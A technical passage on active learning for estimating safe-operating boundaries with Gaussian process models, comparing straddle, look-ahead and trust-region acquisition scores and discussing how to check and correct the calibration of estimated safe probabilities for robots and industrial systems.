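In the two-trial example, widening the range of settings changes which point the straddle selects. On the range from 0 to 3, the highest score is 1.16 at x = 1. On the range from 0 to 4, it is 1.79 at x = 4, so the next trial goes to the edge. The switch happens once the range extends past about 3.2.

A trial at x = 4 would reveal almost nothing about the known boundary, reducing the standard deviation at x = 1 only from 0.593 to 0.590. It could still be useful, since the model gives x = 4 a 0.44 chance of being safe and there could be a second boundary beyond x = 2. But a trial at x = 3.3 would explore that region better, removing about a third more total variance across the range than a trial at x = 4, because it is informative about settings on both sides.

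A smaller multiplier hardly helps, since x = 1 scores highest only if the multiplier is below 0.4. A larger one makes the problem worse, and above about 3.5 the straddle score is highest at the edge even on the range from 0 to 3.

*Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) traces this bias to the kernel. Trials within a length scale of a setting reduce its variance. A setting in the interior can have such trials on every side, but a setting at an edge can't, because part of its neighbourhood lies outside the range. In the example, x = 1 and x = 3 are both at distance 1 from the nearest trial. Regardless of the trials' results, the standard deviation is 0.59 at x = 1, which has trials on both sides, and 0.79 at x = 3, which has them on only one side.

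The effect grows with the number of parameters, because a corner loses part of its neighbourhood along every parameter. This loss also makes a trial at a corner less informative. When the range is much wider than the length scale and there is one parameter, a first trial at a corner removes half as much total variance as a first trial in the middle. With two parameters it removes a quarter as much, and with six it removes 1/64 as much.

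To measure the bias without any test function, Bånkestad and colleagues drew 1,000 random designs of 50 trials for each combination of dimension and length scale. They scored candidate settings for each design and recorded how far the winner was from the nearest edge. Because a cube in many dimensions has most of its volume near its faces, they compared the outcome with a choice that had no preference. They tested three classes of score:

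- Largest variance at the candidate. The winners concentrated at the corners in two dimensions and stayed at the boundary in all the others.
- Largest total reduction in variance across the range. In most cases the winners formed a shell just inside the boundary. A candidate near an edge is very uncertain itself but has weaker correlations with the rest of the range.
- Largest average information about the function's value at other settings. In low dimensions, this shell was further inside. By six dimensions it nearly coincided with the previous one.

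The last two depend on points other than the candidate, so they are not single-point scores. They avoid the corners but still favor certain locations because of the kernel and the shape of the range. The same patterns appeared when Bånkestad and colleagues fitted the kernel to data from three test functions.

The straddle score also includes the mean, which can counteract the bias toward the edges once there is enough data. Bånkestad and colleagues demonstrated this on a function of two parameters with a related score from Bayesian optimization, μ + 2σ. The share of its choices near an edge was 48% after five initial trials, 40% after ten and 15% after 25, compared with about 16% for a choice with no preference.

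*How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) explains why this can take so many trials. When the length scale is short compared with the range, a trial at one corner reduces the variance only near that corner, so the other corners still score highly. A controller with five parameters has 32 corners, more than three times the ten trials in a typical run on the ATRIAS robot. Testing hardware at a corner may also be risky, because every parameter takes an extreme value there.

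### Partial repairs

Bånkestad and colleagues tried a mirrored kernel, which restores some of the missing neighbourhood by acting as if each trial had reflections beyond the edges. With the largest-variance score, it removed 7% of the excess trials near the edges in two dimensions, 12% in three, 15% in four and 28% in six. The correction is only partial because reflections add no new measurements. In the two-trial example, mirroring the kernel at both ends of the range from 0 to 4 lowers the straddle score at x = 4 only from 1.79 to 1.69.

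Jarl and colleagues keep the model unchanged and correct the score. They calculate the average variance at each setting over evenly spread designs with the same number of trials. Where this average is higher than at the centre of the range, they scale the score down in proportion. Choosing the largest uncorrected variance could do worse with few trials than a design fixed in advance, but the correction improved the estimates consistently across 16 synthetic and two real problems. These tests measured accuracy over the whole range, so they don't show how much the correction would help to locate a boundary.

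*Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* (Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier fix, which adds artificial data about whether the function rises or falls at the edges. For a failure boundary, this makes sense only if the engineer knows whether the system becomes safer or less safe towards each edge. An engineer who knows this may do just as well by narrowing the range before starting.

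### Where simple scores are enough

The straddle works well when there are only a few parameters and the results are graded and vary smoothly, as in the lake experiment and the smooth functions of Bryan and colleagues. It is also a sensible first choice for such problems because it runs quickly. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, a whole run on a ten-parameter problem took 0.1 minutes, compared with 4.2 minutes for their own method and 368 minutes for one based on a neural network.

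With many parameters, the straddle loses its advantage. Ngo and colleagues found that σ becomes large almost everywhere, so all points score nearly the same and the choice of the next trial is close to random. On two problems with 1,000 parameters, the straddle found almost none of the region above the threshold.

Jumps in the measured value can also limit how accurate regression becomes. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* describes a simulated ball that comes to rest in one of two valleys, depending on three parameters. Regression with the straddle did well at first but never reached an F1 score of 0.97 within 250 trials, while classifiers reached that score. (The F1 score combines the share of the target region found with the share of points assigned to the region that belong there.) On a simulated genetic switch with four parameters, regression never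 reached 0.95. With only a few dozen trials, an engineer may never reach the stage where this limit matters.

Pass or fail labels make the search harder still. The straddle can use the pass probability and its error bar in place of μ and σ. Letham and colleagues found that this version was among the best methods with two parameters but no better than evenly spread trials with eight. The search keeps returning to the edge of the parameter range because a label gives too little information to lower the variance there much, whereas a single graded reading with little noise would lower it enough to reduce the score.

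## Choosing the next trial by its effect on the whole estimate

A trial at one setting changes the estimate at every setting correlated with it. Look-ahead scores count these changes, which single-point scores ignore.

### Averaging over the possible results

A look-ahead score starts from a cost Q that measures how poor the current estimate is, such as the number of settings the model expects to misclassify. The score of a candidate x is the average drop in this cost:

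score(x) = Q(now) − E_y[Q(after a trial at x returns y)]

Nobody knows the result y in advance, but the model gives a probability for each possible value, and E_y is the average over them. With graded readings, y has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) + σ_n². A result y changes the estimate at any other setting q as follows:

new μ(q) = μ(q) + c(q, x) (y − μ(x)) / (σ²(x) + σ_n²)

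new σ²(q) = σ²(q) − c(q, x)² / (σ²(x) + σ_n²)

Here c(q, x) is the covariance between f(q) and f(x) given the trials so far.

The score treats each trial as if it were the last. An ideal strategy would plan all the remaining trials together, allowing for every possible result. Bect and colleagues explain that this is impractical because, after n trials of a system with d parameters, the plan depends on n(d + 1) numbers, or 60 numbers after ten trials with five parameters. They leave open whether looking two or more trials ahead would help much.

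### Four costs

Stepwise uncertainty reduction (SUR) is the general name for choosing the trial that minimizes the expected remaining uncertainty. For a boundary, the usual cost is the expected number of misclassified settings:

Q = Σ_q min(p(q), 1 − p(q))

The sum runs over a set of reference settings spread across the range, and p is the safe probability. *Estimation of the volume of an excursion set of a Gaussian process* (2006) describes an early version, which chooses the trial that most reduces a bound on the error in the estimated volume. *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets* (2016) applies the idea to a cautious estimate, a set that lies entirely inside the true set with probability 0.95. It chooses trials to reduce the expected volume on which the two sets disagree. A cautious estimate suits a safe set because calling a failing setting safe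 is worse than the reverse.

Targeted integrated variance, which Picheny and colleagues introduced in 2010, adds up the variance that a trial would leave, with more weight near the threshold:

cost after a trial at x = Σ_q w(q) × new σ²(q)

w(q) = exp(−(μ(q) − t)² / 2s²) / (s√(2π)), with s² = σ²(q) + σ_w²

The user chooses σ_w, which sets how wide a band around the threshold counts. With σ_w = 0, the weight is the probability density that the model gives to f(q) = t. The new variance doesn't depend on the trial's result and the weights come from the current model, so there is no need to average over possible results.

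Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues (2016), in *Truncated Variance Reduction*, also work with variances but count only the set M of settings that the model has not yet classified with confidence. Their algorithm, TruVaR, picks the trial with the highest value of

[Σ_{q in M} max(β σ²(q), η²) − Σ_{q in M} max(β × new σ²(q), η²)] / cost(x)

√β is a confidence multiplier, as in LSE, and η is a target for the half-width of the confidence intervals. Once a setting's interval is narrower than the target, narrowing it further adds nothing to a trial's score. When all the remaining settings meet the target, the algorithm lowers η and continues. Dividing by cost(x) favours lower-cost trials, so an engineer can assign a higher cost to settings that take longer to run. The costs must be known in advance.

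The fourth cost adds up the single-point entropy score, H(p), over the reference settings:

Q = Σ_q H(p(q))

The expected drop in this sum is an information gain in bits. Because the sum treats each reference setting separately, it counts information more than once when neighbouring settings share it.

### The two-trial example again

In the example with +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2, suppose the range runs from 0 to 4 and the reference settings are the nine points spaced 0.5 apart. Under the current model, the expected number of misclassified settings is 1.62 out of nine, and the weighted variance with σ_w = 0 is 1.32. The table shows the effect of a single noise-free trial at each of four of these settings. For TruVaR, √β is 1.96, η is 1 and all trials cost the same.

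| x | Straddle | Expected errors left | Weighted variance left | Truncated variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 5.75 |
| 3.5 | 1.48 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 6.68 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The straddle score is highest at the edge, x = 4, but x = 3.5 is best by all three look-ahead scores. A trial at x = 3.5 would reduce the standard deviation from 0.99 to 0.44 at x = 4 and from 0.79 to 0.32 at x = 3. A trial at x = 4 would reduce the standard deviation at x = 3 only to 0.59.

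None of the three leads to a trial at x = 1, the estimated boundary, because a trial there would give little information about settings outside the short stretch between the first two trials. The choice therefore depends on the reference settings. An engineer who doesn't care about settings above 3 should leave them out of the sum, or trials will be wasted on them.

### How much look-ahead saves with graded readings

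Bect and colleagues compared these scores on a simulated structure with two uncertain inputs, which fails when any of its four branches fails. Each run began with ten trials spread across the range. The table gives the number of further trials, averaged over 100 runs, before the estimated probability of failure stayed within a given percentage of the correct value.

| Score | Within 10% | Within 3% | Within 1% |
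|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification probability (single-point) | 21.0 | 29.2 | 36.4 |
| SUR, expected errors | 18.2 | 26.9 | 35.9 |
| SUR, best variant | 16.1 | 25.7 | 36.0 |
| Targeted variance, narrow band | 16.6 | 26.5 | 37.3 |
| Targeted variance, wide band | 21.7 | 52.4 | 79.5 |

Look-ahead saved up to five trials for a rough estimate but almost none for a precise one. It also made slow runs less common. One run in ten needed at least 31 further trials with the single-point score, while one in ten needed at least 22 with the best SUR variant. The wide band did badly because it spread trials over the whole range, and 17% of its runs had not come within 1% after 200 trials.

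Saving these trials takes computing time. For each candidate, SUR has to update the estimate at every reference setting for every possible result. Bect and colleagues represent the possible results by 12 values and keep only the settings with the highest misclassification probabilities, typically 500 out of 30,000. With 500 candidates and 500 reference settings, SUR still has to compute three million updated probabilities per trial. Targeted variance and TruVaR need one variance for each pair of candidate and reference setting, or 250,000. When each trial is a robot run, saving five runs is worth either amount of computing.

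Bogunovic and colleagues prove a guarantee for TruVaR, assuming that the kernel is correct and that trials have diminishing returns, meaning that a trial reduces the variance less when more trials have already taken place. In each round, the total cost is at most a logarithmic factor more than that of the cheapest set of trials that would meet the target, plus the cost of one trial. With high probability, every setting the algorithm classifies is classified correctly, and every setting still unclassified at the end has a value close to the threshold. The proof also covers cases where the engineer can get a less noisy reading at a higher cost, for instance by averaging several runs. The bound is then as good as the one for the best single noise level, and the engineer doesn't need to know that level in advance.

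### Local and global look-ahead

The scores so far are global, since they add up a trial's effect over the whole range. A local look-ahead score measures only the effect at the candidate itself, so it needs no reference settings and takes less computation. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Unifying Active Learning Problems* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2020) uses a local score, the expected drop in entropy at the candidate. Its framework also covers optimization and problems with several thresholds.

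With noise-free graded readings, local look-ahead adds nothing to the single-point scores. The trial shows whether the candidate is safe, so the expected drop in entropy equals the current entropy. Likewise, the local version of SUR becomes the misclassification probability. With either score, the next trial in the example would be at x = 1.

When readings are noisy, a single trial settles less, and the local score depends on the model's uncertainty relative to the noise. Pass or fail labels are the extreme case. For a setting whose latent mean equals the threshold of 0, one label gives 0.19 bits of information about which side of the threshold the setting is on if the latent standard deviation is 1, but only 0.003 bits if it is 0.1. A local score is therefore higher at poorly known settings, which are common at the edges of the range.

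### An exact update for pass or fail labels

After a new label, the latent function no longer has a Gaussian distribution, so the two update formulas for graded readings don't apply. Refitting the classifier for every candidate and both possible labels would be slow, because the search for the best candidate needs many thousands of updates. Letham and colleagues avoided this refitting by finding a closed form for the updated probability that a setting lies below the threshold, even though the updated latent function has none.

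A pass at x means that f(x) plus Gaussian noise is above zero, and a setting q lies below the threshold if f(q) ≤ t. Each condition concerns a Gaussian quantity, and the two quantities are correlated. The probability that both conditions hold is therefore a value of the bivariate normal distribution function, BvN, which standard software computes quickly:

```
a = μ(x) / √(1 + σ²(x))
b = (t − μ(q)) / σ(q)
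r = −c(q, x) / (σ(q) √(1 + σ²(x)))
Z = BvN(a, b; r)

probability of a pass at x:          Φ(a)
q below the threshold, now:          Φ(b)
q below the threshold, after a pass: Z / Φ(a)
q below the threshold, after a fail: (Φ(b) − Z) / Φ(−a)
```

The last two lines apply Bayes' rule. They are exact if the current latent function is Gaussian, but with labels, treating it as Gaussian is already an approximation.

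Suppose the candidate has latent mean 0 and variance 1, and the threshold is 0. Then r is −0.707 and a and b are both 0, so BvN reduces to 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, which gives Z = 0.125. The probability of lying below the threshold starts at 0.5, then falls to 0.125/0.5 = 0.25 after a pass or rises to 0.75 after a fail. Either result reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.81, a gain of 0.19 bits.

For a second setting, also with mean 0 and variance 1, whose covariance with the candidate is 0.5, r is −0.354 and Z is 0.192. A pass at the candidate therefore moves the second setting's probability from 0.5 to about 0.385, a gain of only 0.04 bits. If labels were deterministic, the 1 under the root would disappear, and the gains would be 1 bit at the candidate and 0.08 bits at the second setting. Random labels thus carry little information about neighbouring settings, and a global score has to add many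 small effects.

The update works with any score that depends only on these probabilities, including SUR and information gain. Letham and colleagues also use it in a new score, the expected absolute volume change (EAVC). The estimated volume below the threshold is proportional to the sum of the reference settings' probabilities of lying below it. EAVC is the average size of the change in this volume, up or down, once the trial's label is known. With the two settings above as the reference set, the sum starts at 1 and falls to 0.635 after a pass or rises to 1.365 after a fail, so EAVC is 0.365. One drawback is that changes in opposite directions cancel, so a trial that made one setting look safer and another less safe by the same amount would score zero.

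With labels, SUR has a more serious problem because it can give an informative trial a score of zero. Suppose the candidate's latent mean is 1 instead of 0. The probability that the latent value lies below the threshold is now 0.159, and it would fall to 0.067 after a pass or rise to 0.45 after a fail. Both are below one half, so the setting would be classified as safe either way. The average misclassification probability after the label is therefore still 0.159, and the local SUR score is exactly zero, even though the information gain is 0.12 bits. A single label rarely reverses a classification, so SUR assigns no value to the first of several trials that together might do so.

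### Tests with labels

Letham and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing trials on three simulated problems, with two, six and eight parameters, and on a vision task. They ran each method 280 times per problem, starting from ten initial trials. The baseline was quasi-random sampling, which uses a Sobol sequence, a fixed series of points that fills the range more evenly than random choice. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the model's probability that a setting lies below the threshold and the truth, which is 1 if the setting does and 0 if it doesn't.

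With two parameters, every method designed for boundaries beat quasi-random sampling, and local information gain was among the best. But local information gain did substantially worse than quasi-random sampling with both six and eight parameters, as did the straddle and local SUR with eight. Global information gain and EAVC did well on all the problems.

Letham and colleagues traced the difference to the edges of the range. They counted how often a method chose a setting with at least one parameter within 5% of its limits. On the six-parameter problem the shares were:

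| Method | Trials near an edge |
|---|---|
| Local information gain | 99% |
| Global information gain | 80% |
| EAVC | 55% |
| Quasi-random sampling | 47% |

The last figure follows from geometry, since 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47. Global look-ahead reduces the bias toward the edges, but global information gain doesn't remove it. Like the straddle, local methods keep sampling at the edges because a label there hardly lowers the uncertainty.

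Local information gain did better with a larger initial design. When the first 250 of the 750 trials in a run were quasi-random, it slightly outperformed quasi-random sampling on the six-parameter problem. It still did not match the global methods, which performed about equally well with any initial design of up to 250 trials.

Global SUR was less reliable. An approximate version by Lyu and colleagues generally did better than the exact one, and Letham and colleagues suggest that the approximations encouraged exploration. A likely explanation is that the approximate version holds the mean fixed and lowers only the variance, so a trial scores above zero even when neither label would change the classification, as in the example above.

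For the vision task, one of the researchers looked at 1,000 images and said which side of each contained noise. Letham and colleagues fitted a classifier with six parameters to the answers and used it to simulate responses for the comparison. The straddle and the local methods again failed to beat quasi-random sampling, and the global methods did best. The classifier was a Gaussian process of the same type as the model being evaluated, which makes this an easier test than new answers from a person would be.

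Choosing a trial with a global score generally took less than a second, so computing time was no obstacle. The number of trials is a bigger concern for physical systems, where the ten initial trials alone might use up the budget. These tests provide little evidence about which method is best with so few trials.

### Many parameters

Global look-ahead needs reference settings throughout the range, and the search for the best candidate becomes harder as parameters are added. Ngo and colleagues avoid look-ahead and instead restrict the search to small boxes, known as trust regions. Their method, TRLSE, works as follows:

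1. Run a trial at the centre of each of several randomly placed boxes, and fit a separate Gaussian process to the data in and around each box.
2. Move each box's centre to the point where its local model puts f closest to the threshold. Enlarge the box if the threshold lies near the middle of the plausible values inside it, and shrink it if not.
3. Discard a box that has shrunk to less than half its initial volume, and start a new one where the straddle score of a global model is highest outside the existing boxes.
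4. Run the next trial at the highest local straddle score in any box, and return to step 2.

Ngo and colleagues tested TRLSE with graded readings on eight problems with 10 to 1,000 parameters. By the end of the runs, it was the most accurate method on five problems and tied for first on a sixth. A neural-network method was most accurate on the ten-parameter problem, and the plain straddle was most accurate on a vehicle design problem with 124 parameters. Choosing new boxes at random instead of by the straddle score made no clear difference with ten parameters but gave much worse results with 100.

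The TRLSE paper compares its method with random sampling, the straddle and the neural network, but not with any look-ahead method, so it is unknown whether global look-ahead would have done as well on the smaller problems. The accuracy guarantee covers only settings outside the boxes. The method also needs many trials, since placing the first boxes took 40 trials for the ten-parameter problem and 200 for one with 200 parameters.

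### Curved boundaries and jumps

All these scores depend on the model, and with few trials the model can be badly wrong about the shape of the boundary. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* tests this on three functions of two parameters with increasingly wavy boundaries. It uses a support vector machine, which fits a boundary to the labels without giving error bars. Margin sampling, a common rule, picks the candidates closest to the estimated boundary. Another method simulates a particle moving along that boundary and picks well-separated points from its path. The baseline is again an evenly spread sequence.

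The main measure was the greatest distance between the true boundary and the estimate (the Hausdorff distance), which shows whether a method has missed a whole section. On the waviest boundary, evenly spread trials did best at first. The moving-particle method overtook them later, but margin sampling never did, because it kept refining the sections it had already found and missed others entirely. Choosing well-separated points near the boundary mostly fixed this.

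These three functions are smooth, so the result concerns curvature rather than jumps. The tests with real jumps use simulators, including one of a dam break in which four parameters determine how long the water flows faster than a critical speed. The boundary separates durations above and below 0.2 seconds. Gaussian process regression had trouble reaching acceptable accuracy within 200 simulations, whether it chose trials by the straddle or by the largest variance, and the classifiers did clearly better. The smooth kernel is again the problem, so choosing better trials for the regression may not solve it. The moving-particle method refines the parts of a boundary that the initial trials found, but it has no particular way to find a separate piece.

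### Evenly spread trials as a baseline

Letham and colleagues point out that quasi-random sampling, a weak competitor in optimization, wastes far fewer trials when the target is a boundary that can extend across the whole range. They also note that much of the literature on boundary search never compares its methods with random or quasi-random sampling, and they conclude that every comparison should include quasi-random sampling. In their own tests with six and eight parameters, several adaptive methods did worse than quasi-random sampling, which a comparison of adaptive methods alone would not have shown. Similarly, in one of the earlier tests by Bryan and colleagues, the entropy score did worse than random choice.

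Random sampling does badly when the region of interest is small. On the vehicle problem of Ngo and colleagues, the region above the threshold fills only 3.3% of the range, and random sampling identified almost none of it. They had deliberately raised the threshold until random sampling failed, but safe regions can be just as scarce on real machines, as they were for the nine-parameter controller on ATRIAS.

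An engineer with ten hardware trials cannot run both an adaptive method and a baseline of evenly spread trials on the robot. A rough simulation, like the one Heim and colleagues used to choose their kernel, is enough for a first comparison. If the adaptive method does no better than the baseline there, the engineer has little reason to expect it to do better on the hardware.

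## Whether the estimated probabilities can be trusted

Every acquisition function relies on the model's means and error bars, and so does an engineer choosing settings after the trials. If the error bars are too narrow, some failing settings will have a high estimated probability of being safe. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about nine in ten settings with a 0.9 probability of being safe are safe.

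### Measuring calibration

With graded readings, the usual check is interval coverage. The engineer fits the model without some of the trials, then counts how many of their readings fall inside the model's 95% prediction intervals. Each interval is μ ± 1.96 √(σ² + σ_n²), which includes the noise variance σ_n² because the readings are noisy. The model is overconfident if coverage is well below 95% and underconfident if it is well above. *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (Karvonen et al., 2020) points out that overconfidence can be disastrous in safety-critical applications, while underconfidence leads people to collect more data than they need.

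Coverage does not measure how far a reading lies outside its interval. The mean squared scaled error accounts for this distance by dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation, squaring the result and averaging over the held-out trials. It should be close to 1, and a larger value is a sign of overconfidence.

With pass or fail labels, the engineer can draw a reliability curve. This means grouping the held-out trials by predicted pass probability, say 0.8 to 0.9, and comparing the average prediction in each group with the share that passed. The curve needs many labels, since the pass rate in a group of ten trials near 0.85 has a standard error of 0.11. Two scores summarize the predictions in one number, with p as the predicted pass probability:

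```
Brier score:  average of (p − y)², where y = 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail
log score:    average of −log₂(probability given to the label that occurred)
```

Lower Brier and log scores are better. If a trial fails after a predicted 0.9 probability of passing, it adds 0.81 to the Brier total and 3.3 bits to the log total. After a prediction of 0.999, it adds 1.00 and 10 bits, so the log score penalizes false certainty much more. Both scores also depend on how informative the predictions are. Predicting 0.5 for every trial is perfectly calibrated if half of them pass, but it is useless for finding a boundary.

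When trials are random, these checks test the predicted pass probability but not the safe probability, which depends on the latent function. Suppose one model gives a setting a latent mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another gives it a mean of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 1. Both predict that a trial will pass with probability 0.69. If the required pass rate is 50%, the first model's safe probability is above 0.9999 and the second's is 0.76. A single trial at this setting cannot show which is right, because both models give its outcome the same probability. Many repeated trials could, because they would reveal the setting's actual pass rate. This problem does not arise in a deterministic system, where each label shows whether the setting is safe.

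### Kernel settings fitted to a few trials

Maximizing the marginal likelihood gives a single best value for each kernel setting, and the model then treats these values as known. *Enhancing Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning Through Kernel Diversity* (2026) warns that ignoring the uncertainty in these values can make predictions overconfident.

*Active Learning for Calibrating Entangling Gates via Surrogate-Based Optimization* (Walton, García-Caspueñas and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning a quantum logic gate. With three control parameters, the model has five kernel and noise settings to fit. Judged by the mean squared scaled error, the model was overconfident with 10 training points and underconfident with 50.

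More data doesn't always make the estimated probabilities more reliable. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, studied the squared-exponential kernel with its length scale chosen by maximum marginal likelihood. They proved that regions meant to contain the whole function with a stated probability are overconfident for a large class of functions. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) notes that the true coverage can converge to zero as data accumulate. Hadji and Szábo restored reliable coverage, under some extra conditions, by widening the regions by a logarithmic factor. Their simulations also showed overconfidence in regression and classification with small samples.

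The choice of kernel also matters. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) trained several kernels on the same data from a simulated system with two state variables. The unknown part of the system was a quadratic function, so a quadratic kernel matched its form exactly. The Matérn kernels in the table assume rougher functions than the squared exponential does.

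| Kernel | Typical error | Log marginal likelihood | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.23 | 571.4 | 34% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.84 | 550.6 | 27% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.38 | 566.0 | 74.5% |
| Quadratic | 0.00 | 580.8 | 100% |

The squared-exponential kernel had smaller errors and a higher marginal likelihood than Matérn 5/2, but its intervals covered less than half as many test points. Choosing between the two by marginal likelihood would therefore have selected the worse calibrated kernel. Choosing a rougher kernel does not reliably improve coverage either, since Matérn 3/2 had the lowest coverage here. On a second simulated system, with three connected water tanks, Matérn 3/2 covered at least 99.9% of test points in every tank, while the squared exponential covered only 54% in one of them.

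### Jumps and outliers

A jump in the measured value breaks the smoothness assumption. In the two-trial example, with +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2, suppose the true value is +1 up to x = 0.3 and −1 beyond it. The setting x = 0.5 then fails, but the model gives it a 0.94 probability of being safe. The model's 95% interval for the value there runs from −0.18 to 1.47, so the true value of −1 is 3.9 standard deviations below the mean. Both trials agree perfectly with the model, so the problem can't be detected from the data.

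Occasional extreme readings cause a different problem. The standard model assumes Gaussian noise, so a single outlier can shift the estimated boundary. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski, 2018) considers several remedies. One replaces the Gaussian noise with a Student-t distribution, which allows for outliers. Another fits a classifier using only which side of the threshold each reading is on, so an extreme value counts no more than any other on that side. But the classifier also ignores the size of the ordinary readings, which is a serious loss when there are only ten of them.

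### Approximate inference for labels

A classifier's probabilities can also be wrong because its posterior is an approximation. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared Laplace's approximation and expectation propagation with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow sampling method whose results approach the exact answer as the run gets longer.

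Laplace's approximation is centred on the peak of a skewed posterior, so its pass probabilities are too close to one half. The error was small in the earlier example, where one trial had passed at a setting with latent mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but it grows with the variance of the latent function. If the standard deviation in that example is 5 instead, the exact probability that the next trial passes is 0.91, while expectation propagation gives 0.88 and Laplace's approximation gives 0.77.

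On real data the gap can be much larger. Kuss and Rasmussen trained classifiers to tell handwritten threes from fives, using 767 examples. For one digit, expectation propagation gave a probability below 0.1% of belonging to one of the two classes, while Laplace's approximation gave about 18%. The MCMC samples agreed with expectation propagation.

Such errors rarely change which side of 50% a prediction falls on. When predicting sex in a dataset of 200 crabs, both approximations misclassified 2%. Kuss and Rasmussen also measured how many bits of information the predictions provided beyond guessing, a version of the log score in which higher is better. Expectation propagation scored 0.91 and Laplace's approximation 0.68. Laplace's approximation may therefore locate the boundary for a 50% pass rate well but place the 90% boundary too far inside the safe region, which is cautious but excludes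 usable settings.

Choosing the latent variance σ_f² remains a problem even with better inference. Kuss and Rasmussen found that once σ_f² is large, increasing it further barely changes the marginal likelihood. This is because the labels then determine only the signs of the latent values, which stay the same when all the values are multiplied by the same positive number. The search for the best σ_f² can therefore reach extremely large values, so they suggest capping it.

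### Trials that do not represent the range

An adaptive search often runs its trials near the estimated boundary or, like the local methods that Letham and colleagues tested, at the edges of the range. Coverage measured on these trials may be quite different from coverage elsewhere.

An engineer with too few trials to hold any out might use leave-one-out checks, which remove each trial in turn and predict it from the rest. These checks are too easy when the trials are clustered. With a length scale of 1, a prior standard deviation of 1 and no noise, the predicted standard deviation is 0.10 at a distance of 0.1 from another trial and 0.80 at a distance of 1. If every trial has a close neighbour, the checks test only predictions with small standard deviations, although the engineer also relies on those with large ones.

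Clustered trials may also be poor for fitting the kernel. Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues note in *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets* that trials chosen to improve a set estimate do not necessarily give good kernel parameters. Reserving a few trials at random settings would allow a fairer check of the estimated probabilities, but on a machine limited to ten trials, even three would be a large share of the total.

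### Widening the error bars

The simplest repair is to multiply every predicted variance by the same number. Suppose the nominal 95% intervals cover 80% of held-out readings and the errors are Gaussian with mean zero. Each interval extends 1.96 predicted standard deviations on either side of its center. Since it covers only 80% of readings, that distance equals 1.28 true standard deviations. The true standard deviation is then 1.96/1.28 = 1.53 times the predicted one, so the variance must be multiplied by 1.53² ≈ 2.3.

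If the same factor applies to the variance of f itself, a safe probability of 0.99 drops to 0.94 and one of 0.94 drops to 0.84. A safe probability of 0.5 stays the same, so the estimated boundary doesn't move.

Twenty held-out trials are too few to determine this factor well. If the true coverage is 95%, the measured coverage has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/20), or about 5 percentage points. If the true coverage is 80%, the standard error is 9 points, and an error of that size could lower the factor from 2.3 to 1.5 or raise it to 3.4. A model with 80% coverage also has a 7% chance of having at least 19 of the 20 readings fall inside its intervals, in which case it would appear to need no correction.

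Tonini and colleagues include this kind of rescaling as an optional step in a controller for industrial processes. They use a factor of at least 1, so that it never narrows the error bars, and choose it so that the intervals cover at least 95% of a validation set. They recompute it only between runs, on held-out data. They warn that underestimated variance can make the estimated safe set too optimistic, so they also recommend checking coverage regularly.

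These checks are needed even when no run has violated a constraint. In the first three rounds of learning on the two-variable system, there were no violations, but the 95% intervals covered only 37% of the test points.

Multiplying the variance by one factor across the whole range cannot correct a mean that is wrong in one place. In the example with a jump at x = 0.3, a factor of four would barely bring the true value at x = 0.5 inside the 95% interval. The estimated probability that this setting is safe would still be 0.78, even though it fails.

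*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* describes a more flexible correction that keeps the model's mean but fits a new error distribution to the scaled errors, which helps when the errors aren't Gaussian. It also considers conformal methods, which come up later with safe exploration. Flexible corrections need data, however. Kuss and Rasmussen also tested a support vector machine on the crab data, using a curve fitted to held-out data to turn its output into probabilities. It too misclassified 2%, but its predictions provided only 0.05 bits more information than guessing because it gave some wrong answers probabilities close to 1. They explain that such a curve can be poor when the held-out data contain too few errors.

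### Averaging over kernel settings

An engineer can average the predictions of several kernels instead of choosing one, weighting each by its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. In the two-trial example, the engineer might consider length scales of 0.5, 1 and 2 equally likely before the trials.

| Length scale | Marginal likelihood | Weight | Safe probability at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
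| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.13 | > 0.99 |

The weighted average is 0.87. The two trials reduce the weight of the longest length scale but barely distinguish the other two, so the average still depends heavily on which length scales the engineer considered plausible. Averaging also isn't always more cautious than using the best-fitting length scale, which here gives a lower probability of 0.77.

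With many kernel settings, the average becomes an integral that requires MCMC or variational inference. According to *Enhancing Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning Through Kernel Diversity*, averaging this way makes predictions more robust but takes a lot of computing when the model has to be refitted after every trial. Ensembles avoid the integral by keeping a fixed list of kernels and updating their weights as in the table. When each trial is a run on hardware, the extra computing time usually matters little.

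*Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) adds that full averaging might be counterproductive in simple problems. It is more useful for complex kernels with many settings, where overfitting is more likely and harder to detect. A kernel with a separate length scale for each gain of a robot controller has the same problem if there are only ten trials. Averaging covers only the kernels being averaged, so if they all assume a smooth function, the average won't allow for a jump.

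### Sets that are safe as a whole

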